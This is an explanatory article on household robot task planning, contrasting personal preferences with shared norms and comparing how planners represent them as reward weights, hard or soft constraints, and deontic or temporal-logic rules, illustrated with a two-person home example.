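# Personal preferences and shared norms in robot task planning

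## What a household request leaves the robot to decide

Robot task planning turns a request and a description of the scene into a sequence of high-level actions, such as "open the fridge" or "pick up the mug". Other software then works out how the robot's arm and wheels must move for each action. In a home, the planner has to settle many things that the request does not mention. Some of them fall under a norm, a standard of behaviour that people in a group or setting expect of one another. Others depend on a preference, one person's inclination towards one acceptable outcome or way of acting over another. Home robots are at an early stage. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) reported that startups were only starting to test humanoid robots for home use, and that experts expected wider adoption to take years.

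### From a request to a plan

In classical planning, someone writes out the goal in full. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes planning as finding a sequence of actions that turns a starting state into one that satisfies a goal. In the paper's example, a truck in Paris must deliver a package to London. The planner receives a formal list of the objects, the starting state, the possible actions and the goal, and it returns a plan to load the package, drive to London and unload it. Any plan that reaches the goal is acceptable, and a program can check whether a plan reaches it.

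*TaskGround* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a grandmother who tells her robot that rain is coming into the office and that her grandson will call soon, and asks it to get her cup and the small table ready there. She does not mention the window, or that the cup and table are dirty. The robot should still close the window, wipe the table, wash the cup and only then put the cup on the table.

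Li and colleagues define this task formally. The input is a pair (S₀, u), where S₀ is the scene and u is the request. The scene is a graph whose nodes are rooms, objects, surfaces and containers, and whose edges are relations such as "on" and "inside". The output is a list of actions a₁, …, a_T, each applying one of the robot's skills to things in the scene, as in Close(window) or Place(cup, table). The request also depends on a second pair, (G, P), which the planner is not given and has to infer. G holds the conditions that should be true at the end, and P holds the requirements on order, such as cleaning the table before putting a cup on it. Their system fills some of the gaps with fixed rules, such as closing an appliance before turning it on, that describe households in general and contain no information about the grandmother herself.

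Researchers began using language models for this work because the models had been trained on a great deal of text about everyday tasks. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022) used them to break household tasks into numbered steps. Two of its lists for the task "Read" differ in where the reading happens and how it begins. One involves fetching a novel and ends on a chair in the bedroom, while the other starts in the home office with switching on the light. Both are good ways to read a book, and the word "Read" gives no reason to choose between them.

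A fluent list can also contain steps that the robot cannot take. A language model asked for help with a spilled drink may recommend a vacuum cleaner even if the kitchen doesn't have one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, addressed this by having the model score a fixed set of skills. For each skill, the language model supplies the probability that it is a sensible next step for the instruction, and a separately trained function supplies the probability that it would succeed from the current state. Their system, SayCan, multiplies the two probabilities, runs the skill with the highest product, adds it to the list and repeats until the best next step is "done". Over 101 tasks on a real robot, SayCan performed nearly twice as well as versions that ignored what was physically possible. But neither probability depends on who is speaking, so two people who give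 the same instruction in the same kitchen get the same plan.

Language models have since become much better at classical planning. Corrêa and colleagues gave several of them 360 newly made tasks. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best classical planner in the comparison solved 234. But each task came with an explicit goal, so the models only had to find a way to reach it. The grandmother's robot would fail earlier, when it has to work out what the goal is.

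### Where facts about the user enter the plan

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to close that gap with stored facts about the person and the home. The system adds a planner above an unmodified vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a short instruction into arm movements. The planner is a general-purpose vision-language model with a very long prompt, which contains the request, the current camera image, the results of earlier steps, descriptions of the available skills, and two plain-text memories. The planner returns a list of subtasks, each with an instruction for the arm or for another tool, such as a web search for the weather.

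The user memory has one file per person, covering identity, habits and preferences, belongings (with a photograph where there is one), and standing prohibitions labelled "avoid". The scene memory has one section per place, listing what the robot last saw there or heard was there. Both go into the prompt with every request, along with rules for reading them. The planner must treat "avoid" entries as hard prohibitions. A wish in the current request overrides the stored profile, but only for that task. The robot may go to a remembered location to check for an object, but it must see the object before it plans to pick it up.

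In the sandwich test, "Make me a sandwich" yields toast, lettuce, toast when the user's profile is vegetarian, and toast, ham, lettuce, toast after the profile changes. The robot got 24 of 24 subtasks right from memory after a restart, and 20 of 24 when the user had revised the diet in between. In a second test, it packed items for outings such as a run or a trip to the gym. It got 16 of 16 subtasks right with the user's habits in memory, but 16 of 20 without them, because it fell back on a generic default, the choice a planner makes when it has no evidence about the particular user. These numbers are small, and they count subtasks, so one bad plan can account for several errors. Wang and colleagues also picked some habits because they differ from what most people would pack, which widens the gap. Still, a robot can't work out from common sense that a particular user takes a phone charger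 to the gym.

### Ana's request

Ana and Ben share a home. Ana comes in with the shopping, puts the bags on the kitchen table, and asks the robot to put the shopping away and clear the table. She keeps eggs in the pantry. One of the mugs on the table belongs to Ben. Ben's bedroom door is closed. Her request does not settle any of the following:

- Where each item goes. The eggs could go in the pantry or the fridge, and the same question comes up again for the bread, the tomatoes and everything else in the bags.
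- What "clear" covers. Empty bags and dirty plates, surely. A half-finished letter or a cup of tea that is still warm, perhaps not.
- What to do with Ben's mug: wash it, put it in the shared cupboard, leave it where it is, or take it to his room.
- Whether the robot may open Ben's door, or should knock, or should leave his things outside.
- The order of work. Frozen food will not wait, but a cluttered table leaves nowhere to unpack.
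- Whether to start at once or ask Ana first, and how many questions she will put up with.

Asking helps when the robot can detect that information is missing. *OntoPlan* (2026) tests a robot on ten ambiguous instructions, including one to put the coffee cups back where they originally were. The robot asked where that was. It failed when it received a fixed automatic reply and succeeded when the user answered that the cups belonged in a kitchen on another floor. The household agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) follows a written rule for when to ask, which lists words such as "favorite", "preferred" and "my" as signs that a task depends on taste. Ana's request contains none of these words. The rule also covers tasks that are "unclear or incomplete", but a planner with a confident generic default for eggs will not flag her request as unclear, so it will put them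 in the fridge and report success.

CarryOn would probably get the eggs right, since one line in Ana's profile is enough. Ben's mug is harder. The planner's prompt includes everyone's file, with an instruction to use only the facts about the person who is asking. That is sensible for packing a gym bag, and in the packing test, with two people's profiles in memory, the robot got 16 of 18 subtasks right. But taken literally, the instruction also excludes the entry in Ben's file that records the mug as his. The closed door has no natural place in CarryOn's memory, which has a file for each person and a section for each place but nowhere to put a rule for the whole household. Somebody could enter "avoid Ben's room" in Ana's profile, but the rule would then not apply when a visitor gave the order.

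### Rewards, constraints and evidence

Text in a prompt can steer a planner, but older methods specify more exactly what happens when two considerations conflict.

A reward is a number that ranks courses of action, with higher being better; a cost is the same thing with the sign reversed. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the common form, a weighted sum:

R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + w_kφ_k(ξ)

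Here ξ is what the robot does, each φ is a measurable feature of that behavior, and each w is the feature's weight. Their robot carries things across a cluttered surface, so the features are physical, such as the distance from a laptop or how upright a coffee cup stays. For Ana's request, they might be the number of items in the place she would choose, the minutes taken and the number of closed doors opened. All the features are put on one scale, so a plan can make up for a bad score on one with a good score on another.

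A hard constraint does not allow that trade, because every acceptable plan must satisfy it. A soft constraint is a condition that a plan may break for a stated penalty. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, added both to the standard language for writing down planning problems. Their conditions can apply to the end of the plan or to its whole course, with operators such as "always", "at most once" and "sometime before". Each soft constraint has a weight, and the planner looks for the valid plan with the lowest total weight of broken constraints. In one of their examples, three soft constraints have weights 10, 5 and 1. A plan that breaks the first and third scores 11, while a plan that breaks the second and third scores 6, so the second plan is better. Baier and McIlraith (2008), in *Planning with Preferences*, reviewed the languages and planners of this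 kind that soon followed. Gerevini and Long's language uses the keyword "preference" for any soft constraint, whether it comes from one person's taste, a house rule or the price of fuel.

A hard constraint on entering Ben's room can lead the robot to act differently than a heavily weighted soft one would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that entering the room carries a penalty of 10 and each thing left on the table carries a penalty of 2. If four of Ben's things that belong in his room are on the table, leaving them there adds up to 8, so the robot stays out. With six things the total is 12, so the robot goes in, even though nothing about Ben's privacy has changed. A hard constraint would keep the robot out in both cases. It would also keep the robot out if Ben were calling for help from inside, unless somebody had written in that exception.

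Someone has to supply the weights, or the robot has to learn them. One source of evidence is a demonstration, a recorded example of a person doing a task, from which the robot infers what that person wants. TidyBot, an earlier tidying robot, learned in a similar spirit where a person likes things to go. The inference also needs a prior, which is what the robot believes before it has seen any evidence. Merker and colleagues combine the two by Bayes' rule:

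P(w | D) ∝ P(D | w) · P(w)

P(w) is the prior over the weights, D is the set of demonstrations, and P(D | w) is the probability that a person with weights w would give those demonstrations. Researchers usually assume that people mostly show what they want, but make some mistakes.

A small made-up case gives the feel of it. Say the robot starts out 90% sure that Ana is a fridge person where eggs are concerned, and that people put eggs in their usual place nine times out of ten. It then watches her put eggs in the pantry once. The probability that she is a pantry person rises from 10% to 50%. After a second time it is 90%. With a prior of 99% for the fridge, the same two observations would bring it only to 45%. So a good deal depends on where the prior comes from. (Li and colleagues also speak of "household priors", but they mean their fixed rules, which no amount of watching would change.)

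People demonstrating a task cannot attend to everything at once, so they teach some features well and others hardly at all. In one of Merker and colleagues' examples, a user shows the robot how to carry coffee but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. A robot that assumes the user chose that distance deliberately learns something false about it. Merker and colleagues instead use a flat prior for the neglected feature, then have the robot ask the user to choose between movements that differ in it. In simulation, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In Ana's kitchen, the neglected feature may well be the door. If she puts the shopping away a dozen times without going near Ben's room, the recordings won't show whether the household treats closed doors as private.

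Anyone building a planner for Ana and Ben therefore has to choose whether to represent "eggs in the pantry" and "stay out of Ben's room" as weights, constraints, or lines of text. That choice determines what the robot must learn. To set a weight, it needs enough evidence to estimate how much keeping the eggs in the pantry matters compared with, for example, ten minutes of Ana's evening. To apply a hard constraint, it needs to find out which rooms the rule covers and who can lift it. To use a line of text, it needs someone to have stated the preference or rule.

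Studies also differ in what they score the finished plan against. Li and colleagues check it against goals and an order of steps set in advance, while Wang and colleagues also consider the user's profile. In *NormAct*, whose test scenes include private rooms and other people's belongings, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) score the norm separately from the goal, since a planner can reach the same goal with or without breaking the norm. A robot that puts the eggs in the fridge breaks no norm, but it goes against Ana's preference. If it opens Ben's door to return his mug, it may leave the table exactly as Ana wanted and still breach the norm of respecting Ben's privacy.

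## How a norm differs from a preference

People are entitled to hold one another to a norm, but not to a personal preference. Both produce regular behavior, so a robot that only watches people can confuse them. If Ana always puts her eggs in the pantry and always knocks before going into Ben's room, a log of her actions will show both as things she does every time. It won't show that Ben has a right to complain if she stops knocking but no right to complain about where she puts her eggs.

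### What people expect of one another

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, gives a formal definition. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if enough people in P know that R exists and applies in S, and prefer to follow it there provided they believe two things:

- that enough other people follow R in S (an empirical expectation);
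- that enough other people expect them to follow R in S (a normative expectation), which for some people must come with the possibility of reward or punishment.

S has to be a situation where people gain by cooperating but each has some reason to cheat, such as cutting a cake when nobody is looking.

People who follow a norm do prefer to follow it, but only if others follow it too and expect them to. Bicchieri contrasts this with brushing her teeth, which she would keep doing even if everyone else stopped. People in Pittsburgh expect one another to wear coats in winter and would be puzzled by someone without one, but each person wears a coat because of the cold. Ana's preference about eggs is similar, since it doesn't depend on what others do or expect. Her knocking follows a norm if she would stop on learning that nobody else in the house knocks or minds.

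Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for informal rules that often require people to give something up. A household planner needs a wider notion, because people also hold one another to written house rules and to conventions such as which bin the glass goes in. But her definition allows a norm to exist among only a few people, which matters a good deal for robots. A local norm, meaning one that holds only in one household, community or culture, is therefore still a norm. The same behavior can also be a norm in one group and optional in another. In her example, office workers may ignore dress-down Friday, while a Los Angeles gang punishes members who depart from its dress code.

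In everyday speech, "norm" can also mean whatever is normal. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, separate the descriptive norm, which is what most people do, from the injunctive norm, which is what most people approve or disapprove of. In their first experiment, they put handbills under the windshield wipers of cars in a hospital parking garage that had no trash cans, and watched what 139 returning visitors did with them. When the researchers had covered the floor with litter, 41% of visitors threw the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% when the floor had been cleaned. Among visitors to the littered garage who had also just seen someone drop a handbill, 54% did. According to earlier research, most of the visitors' society endorsed the rule against littering, but a robot that learned norms from what most of that last group did would learn to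 litter.

A typical preference is the choice most people make, whether or not anyone expects it of them. The term is useful for choices such as where to keep eggs, because calling the usual place a "descriptive norm" suggests that people who keep them elsewhere have to justify it.

### Carry-over, waiver and objection

Psychologists who study how children learn norms look for two features, which *The emergence of human prosociality* describes as binding force and generality. Binding force means that people ought to act in a certain way, and generality means that the norm applies equally to everyone who takes part in a practice. A designer can test for each feature and, as a third test, ask who may lift the rule.

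One way to test for generality is to change the person while keeping the setting, then change the setting while keeping the person. Ana will probably look for a cupboard to put her eggs in even in a rented cottage, while Ben may reach for the fridge even in Ana's kitchen, so the cupboard habit is Ana's preference. Knocking before entering a room is a norm of the house. It applies to Ana, Ben, a visitor and the robot, and Ana might stop knocking if she moved somewhere people wander in and out of each other's rooms. The test is rough because people who live together come to share tastes, and people take their manners with them when they travel.

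Whether someone can waive a rule is often easier to check. Ana can waive her preference about the eggs by saying "put the eggs in the fridge this week". She can't give the robot permission to go through Ben's door, but Ben can. Privacy is still a norm and not just Ben's preference, because the norm is that people should ask him. A planner therefore needs to know whether the person giving the order can release the robot from the rule without anyone else's agreement.

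The last test is whether other people may object to a breach. Annoyance alone is not grounds for objecting. Bicchieri points out that it makes no sense to resent a computer for breaking down, but a buyer can reasonably resent a seller who should have known about the defect and disclosed it. Resentment presupposes an expectation that people regard as legitimate. If Ana has told the robot to use the pantry and it uses the fridge anyway, she may well complain. But her complaint is about being ignored, and it rests on a norm that helpers follow reasonable instructions. Her preference gives her no grounds to complain if Ben keeps his own eggs in the fridge.

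A bystander's objection is especially good evidence of a norm rather than a preference. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) describes a visitor in a foreign cafeteria who sees someone carry a tray across the room to return it. That person may like returning trays or may be following a norm. Then a second diner leaves a tray behind, and a third loudly scolds the second for it.

An example with invented numbers shows why the scolding matters so much. Suppose the visitor thinks a norm and a widespread liking for tidy tables are equally likely, and that either would lead nine diners in ten to return their trays. Watching another hundred diners do so doesn't change the odds. But suppose a bystander would scold an offender one time in five if there is a norm, and one time in a hundred if there isn't. Then a single scolding raises the probability of a norm from 50% to 95%. However, a robot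 may wait a long time to hear one in a house where everybody complies.

### How young children draw the line

Children start solving the same problem in infancy. In *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* (Liu and Sun, 2018), 13-month-old infants watched an actor repeatedly choose one object over another of a different shape. The researchers then changed the objects' colors and positions. The infants looked longer, which psychologists usually read as surprise, when the same actor switched to the other object. But they did not extend the first actor's preference to a new actor.

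By about age four, children use the kind of action they see to predict whether someone else will do the same. In *Is It Personal or Is It Social?*, Flanagan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied 420 preschoolers in the United States and China. Each child watched someone carry out a series of actions, then predicted what a new person would do. The experimenters presented the actions as personal preferences, names for things, object functions or rules of a game. Children expected the new person to do the same most often for names and least often for preferences, which give no reason to expect others to act alike. Object functions and game rules fell in between.

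Flanagan and colleagues also varied whether the actions looked random. The effect of this depended on the kind of action, and so did the effect of culture. This is a reason not to set a fixed number of repetitions at which a habit counts as a norm, since even a four-year-old interprets ten identical choices of a snack differently from ten identical moves in a game.

According to Rhodes and Chalik (2013), Charles Kalish's 2012 research found that preschoolers who had just learned about a group did not expect its members to like the same games. However, Shutts and Kalish (2021), in *Intuitive sociology*, cite the same research, along with an earlier study, for the finding that young children readily attach norms to new groups and tend to expect every member to follow them. They add that preschoolers may expect more consistency between members of a group than from one person over time, and only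 later come to see people as having stable traits. This is hard to reconcile with the infants who expected an actor to stick to her choice, although the tasks were very different.

Children's choice of pronoun reflects the difference between norms and preferences. In *That's how "you" do it*, researchers asked 132 children aged 3 to 10 either what "you do" with something, such as a bike, or what "you like to do" with it. The children used "you", meaning people in general, more often when answering the first question, and "I" more often when answering the second. A second study found the same pattern in conversations between 28 parents and their children aged 2 to 4.

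The most direct comparison is *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* (Li, Britvan and Tomasello, 2021), in which 104 children aged about three and a half helped set up a pretend tea party at Duke University. The host gave each child a blue sticker to mark them as one of the group. For the plate, cup, tea and snack in turn, the child picked a favorite from four options. The child then watched what seemed to be a video call, in which an adult or a six-year-old turned down three of the options and chose an unappealing one, such as asparagus for the snack. For two of the items, the speaker gave a norm as the reason ("For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of snack"), and for the other two, a preference ("For my tea party today, I feel like using this snack"). The researchers counted how often children switched from their favorite to the speaker's choice.

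Children did so in 28% of the norm trials and about 18% of the preference trials, and only the norm figure was above chance. The difference held whether the speaker was an adult or a child, so deference to adults probably doesn't explain all of it. But the two sentences differ in at least four ways ("we" versus "I", "always" versus "today", the group's parties versus the speaker's own, and a kind of snack versus one snack), and the experiment can't show which of these caused the difference.

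The study also provides little evidence about whether children object when others act differently. When a puppet later departed from the speaker's choices, children protested only 6% of the time. *The Early Ontogeny of Social Norms* (Rakoczy and Schmidt, 2013) reviews better evidence, from research in which young children actively enforce norms on other people.

The norm sentence in the tea party reported what the group always does, without using the word "should", and some children treated that as a reason to go along. Li, Britvan and Tomasello cite another study in which children inferred how members of a group ought to behave from how they do behave. This may be a good way for a child to join a culture quickly, but a robot would be wrong to make the same inference about Ana's eggs.

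### Hard cases

The three tests give these answers for six household cases:

| Case | Who it carries over to | Who can waive it | Who may object to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guest's nut allergy | The guest, wherever she eats | Nobody can make the nuts safe | Anyone at the table |
| Ben's mug | Everyone who might use it | Ben | Ben, or anyone who sees it taken |
| Ben's closed bedroom door | Everyone in the home | Ben | Ben, or anyone else in the home |
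| No shoes indoors | Everyone in this home, including visitors | The household | Anyone in the household |
| Elders served first at a festival | Everyone serving at that meal | The family, perhaps the elders | Anyone at the meal |
| Ana's shirts in a drawer | Ana, in any bedroom she uses | Ana | Only Ana |

A guest's nut allergy is a fact about her body. It matters to the robot because of a general norm against serving people food that will harm them, which in her case rules out nuts. A planner might store the allergy beside "dislikes olives", as one more factor to weigh, because it also belongs to one guest and applies wherever she eats. But she can decide to put up with olives, while nuts would be unsafe for her whatever she decided.

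Ben's mug is a similar case. The norm is that people leave one another's things alone unless they have permission. The robot has to learn separately that this mug is Ben's, which is a fact. He may also like it on a particular hook, which is a preference. "Ben's mug goes on the hook" is a poor summary of the norm, the fact and the preference.

It is hard to know whether any norm applies to the door. In some homes a closed door means "keep out", and in others it keeps the heat in or the cat off the bed. Watching people won't settle the question because, as Bicchieri notes, when people obey a prohibition nobody sees the forbidden behavior, and its absence could have some other cause. The only way to find out is to learn what people believe and expect, which in Ben's case may be as simple as asking him.

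The shoe rule may have started as a preference. Perhaps Ana liked clean floors and took off her own shoes, Ben went along to please her, and eventually both expected it of visitors. The household then has a local norm, even if Ben has never cared about the floors. Ana can no longer drop it by changing her mind, because Ben can tell her off if she walks in wearing boots. A profile that still records "Ana prefers no shoes" is out of date, and a robot relying on it might let Ben's friends keep their shoes on.

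The norm at the festival depends on the occasion as well as the family. On an ordinary day, the same people may serve whoever is hungriest. It can also be hard to know whether someone is waiving the norm. If a grandmother says "feed the children first", a robot new to the family has no way to tell whether she means it or is making a polite refusal that everyone expects the server to resist.

Where the shirts go is a matter of preference as long as the drawer is Ana's own. If she and Ben share a chest and have agreed that the top drawer is hers, putting his shirts there breaks that agreement, even though most people keep shirts in drawers.

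### Why a majority does not make a norm

Suppose a robot's training data show that most people fold their shirts into a drawer, and Ana hangs hers up. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. Most people put their shirts in a drawer.
2. If most people do something, they do it because they think people should.
3. If most people think that people should do something, it is a norm.
4. A norm applies to everyone, so this one applies to Ana.
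5. Therefore Ana's shirts should go in a drawer.

Even if the first premise is true, the second is false for coats in Pittsburgh and for toothbrushes, and there is no reason to think it is true for shirts. People may use drawers because the bedroom came with a chest of drawers. People can also often do what their society disapproves of, as they did in the parking garage.

The third premise is closer to the truth, but it leaves out what people believe about one another. Bicchieri cites a survey of Oregon landlords in the early 1970s, who all said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. Beliefs like these can sustain a norm after most people have privately stopped agreeing with it, and they can keep a widely shared opinion from becoming a norm. The fourth premise ignores that a norm binds the group that holds it, and the people in the training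 data may not belong to Ana's group.

A more careful version of the argument treats a majority practice as evidence of a norm. Cialdini and colleagues observe that what people approve of is often what they typically do, so a common practice should make a norm somewhat more likely. The evidence is weaker if people would have behaved the same way without a norm. Carrying a tray across a cafeteria takes effort, so if nearly everybody does it, convenience is a poor explanation. Putting a shirt in a drawer takes no extra effort. Most choices about where to put objects in a home are similar, so even a very large majority is weak evidence of what anyone expects.

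A robot trained on majority placements has therefore learned a typical preference. When the robot knows nothing about Ana, the usual place for shirts is a sensible default, and averaging many people's placements is one way to find it. But if the designer labels the result a norm, Ana's hangers look like a violation for the robot to correct rather than her own preference.

Counting can also miss norms that exist. Bicchieri recounts Colin Turnbull's description of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that neighbors couldn't offer help that the owner would later have to repay. An observer would have seen very few favors given or returned, even though the norm of repaying them was strong.

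### Whether any domestic norm is universal

If some norms held in every home, a manufacturer could build them in before shipping the robot. Coggins and Steinert, writing about norm-compliant robots, quote an earlier view that social robots need some capacity for "acquiring norms of the locale they find themselves in". The more norms vary from home to home, the more of them a robot would have to learn after it arrives.

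Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, put 15 situations to 301 people in the United States and 435 in China. For each situation, respondents rated two or three possible robot actions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers reported six of the situations, and the average ratings for selected actions in five of them were:

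| Situation | Robot's action | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire or burst pipe while the owner is in the bathroom | Barge in | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Someone asks for an opinion of an outfit | Judge honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| | Be tactful | 3.94 | 5.14 |
| A dinner guest may be allergic to a dish | Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Do nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |
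| Payment details are missing for a grocery order | Ask the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| | Look them up in past purchases | 3.72 | 4.47 |
| A person approaches on the wrong side of a hallway | Keep to the right | 2.65 | 3.34 |
| | Move aside to accommodate the person | 5.61 | 4.64 |

American and Chinese respondents both wanted the robot to ask about payment and to get out of the way in the hallway. In the allergy case, both groups preferred a third option, telling only the owner. They disagreed about the outfit and about the bathroom, where Americans wanted the robot to barge in and Chinese respondents narrowly preferred a knock. Preferences also depended on the circumstances. People were more willing to have the robot burst in for a fire than for a pipe, and Chinese respondents favored tact for the owner or a friend but honesty for a stranger.

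Two countries are too few to establish that a norm is universal, but they can show that one isn't, and no single ranking of safety, privacy and politeness fits the answers from both. But the survey asked people only what a robot should do, not what they thought others expected or whether they would object if a robot did something else. The bathroom options were worded in terms of saving "me" and protecting "my privacy", so some respondents may have been stating a preference about their own bathroom. The samples also differed, with the Americans about ten years older on average and women making up nearly two thirds of the Chinese respondents. Li, Milani and colleagues call their results preliminary.

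The better candidates for universal norms are much broader. Shutts and Kalish describe research in India in which children aged 9 to 15 recognized different norms for Hindus and Muslims but applied the principle of avoiding harm equally to both. A rule against hurting people could probably go into every robot. It would require the robot to take the guest's allergy seriously, but wouldn't determine whether the robot should interrupt dinner or speak quietly to the host.

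A separate set of rules for each country would not solve the problem either. Country accounted for 39% of the variation in how people rated doing nothing about the allergy, but only about 4% in how they rated barging into the bathroom. A robot could therefore infer very little from the country about whether the person in the bathroom wants it to knock.

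## Representing and learning shared norms

A planner can respect a norm only if it can check its plans against that norm. Most systems therefore break a norm into a context, an action or outcome, and a status, which is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. For example, entering Ben's room (the action) might be forbidden (the status) when the door is closed and Ben hasn't invited anyone in (the context).

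### Writing a norm down

The three statuses come from deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties and permissions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on agents that follow norms, writes them with the usual symbols O, F and P. It also separates regulative norms, which use these symbols, from constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. "Don't enter a private room uninvited" is regulative, and "a bedroom with its door closed counts as private" is constitutive. Many households that share the first rule differ on the second, so a robot that stores them separately has less to relearn when it moves to a new home.

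Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, take this separation further. They write norms in terms of general roles, actions and objects, as in must((buyer, pay, seller)). A second layer, the grounding, connects those terms to a real setting. In their example, children playing football in a meadow choose two trees as goalposts and one child as goalkeeper, and the rules of football apply unchanged. The norm in Ana and Ben's home could be mustNot((helper, enter, privateRoom)), with the robot grounded as a helper and Ben's bedroom as a private room. If Ben swaps bedrooms with a lodger, only the grounding changes.

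### Norms as formulas with weights

A robot with several norms will sooner or later be unable to obey them all. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, worked out how a simulated vacuum cleaner can plan in that situation. They write each norm as a pair ⟨w, φ⟩. The weight w is a positive number for how much the norm matters. The formula φ is in linear temporal logic, which adds to ordinary logic the operators X (at the next step), F (at some future step), G (at all future steps) and U (until). The vacuum cleaner has four norms:

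| Norm | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all the rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | G (human(h) → (¬talk(r) U ¬talking(h))) | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or let them be injured | G (human(x) → ¬injured(x)) | 40,000 |

The method then works as follows:

1. The designer describes the home as a Markov decision process. This lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Labels on the states record facts such as whether the rooms are clean.
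2. A program turns each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the labels step by step and keeps track of whether the robot is complying.
3. At every step, the planner chooses whether to keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a norm freezes its automaton, so the breach doesn't register, but the planner pays the norm's weight.
4. The planner merges the home and all the automata into one larger decision process and looks for the behavior with the lowest expected cost. A suspension t steps from now costs γᵗw, with γ set to 0.99, so later breaches count for slightly less.

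The option to suspend a norm solves a problem with earlier planners of this kind, which looked for the behavior most likely to satisfy every formula. When the formulas conflict, every behavior has zero chance of satisfying them all, so the planner cannot rank a robot that misses some dust above one that lets a person step on glass.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tried the method in four scenarios. In the first, the robot's only duty is to clean. It can't always fulfill this duty, because a person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. It cleans as long as it can, then suspends the duty to recharge, since a dead battery would mean suspending it forever.

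The second scenario adds a puddle that would damage the robot but will evaporate in three steps. Waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701, while vacuuming up the water costs 200. The robot waits, and cleans the other room in the meantime if needed.

The third scenario has broken glass instead, which won't go away by itself. The person has a one-in-eight chance of walking into the room at each step, so ignoring the glass for one step costs at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up damages the robot but costs only 200, so the robot does it at once.

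In the fourth scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. Reaching them takes one step, and there is an 80% chance they will still be talking by then, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Once the person knows about the glass, the robot no longer has to remove it. Leaving it there breaks the cleaning norm at every future step, which adds a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass on the floor permanently.

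Few households would want that result, which depends on γ. If γ were 0.995, the same sum would come to about 204, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. But without discounting or something like it, the sum is infinite for any norm that the robot breaks forever, however trivial the norm is.

The method also becomes slower as norms are added, because the planner has to consider every combination of keeping and suspending them. Four norms give 16 combinations at each step, and 20 give more than a million. Somebody also has to supply the formulas, weights and transition probabilities before the robot starts.

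### Norms and desires on one scale

Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner gives norms priority. It first works out which actions keep the cost of violations to a minimum, and any other goal can only affect the choice among those actions. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, let an agent trade norms against what it wants. In their simulation, agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent has a reward function R for its own desires and a cost C(ν) for breaking each norm ν. Writing their formula norm by norm, the agent tries to maximize

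R′ = R − Σ P(ν | h) · C(ν) · ν(h)

where h is the history so far, ν(h) is 1 if the agent's behavior breaks the norm and 0 if it doesn't, and P(ν | h) is the agent's confidence that the norm exists. An agent that is only half sure of a norm therefore counts half the cost of breaking it.

Oldenburg and Tan represent a prohibition as a set of actions and an outcome that those actions must not bring about. One prohibition forbids an agent to move onto a square that has apples on it and is in someone else's territory. They represent an obligation as a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

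The agents also plan differently for prohibitions and obligations. Normally, an agent collects reward while avoiding forbidden outcomes, and ignores obligations. When something triggers an obligation, the agent stops collecting apples and looks for the way to reach the required goal with the lowest total penalty, still counting any prohibitions it breaks. If several obligations are active, it handles them in the order they arose.

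This makes planning much easier, but it would cause trouble in a kitchen. Suppose the household expects the robot to wash the plates within an hour of dinner. A planner that ignores obligations until they are triggered may begin a two-hour job just before dinner ends. Once it starts washing the plates, it ignores the ice cream melting on the counter unless putting frozen food away is also an obligation, and even then it would finish the plates first.

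### A penalty or a prohibition on Ben's door

Suppose that Ben is somewhere in the house and the robot has some of his things to return. Putting them straight into his closed bedroom saves 4 minutes per item compared with finding him and handing them over. With a soft constraint, going in carries a single penalty worth 10 minutes. With these invented numbers, the robot would act as follows:

| Situation | Value of entering | With the penalty | With a hard constraint |
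|---|---|---|---|
| One item | 4 minutes | Stays out | Stays out |
| Two items | 8 minutes | Stays out | Stays out |
| Three items | 12 minutes | Enters | Stays out |
| Ben calls for help | Far more than 10 minutes | Enters | Stays out |

Because the penalty applies once per visit, the robot has a reason to let Ben's things pile up until there are three. If a designer instead applied the 10-minute penalty to each item the robot carries in, no number of items would justify entering. The penalty could also grow with the time spent inside, as it would in Kasenberg and Scheutz's system if the formula forbade being in the room rather than opening the door. The effect of a weight therefore depends on what counts as one violation.

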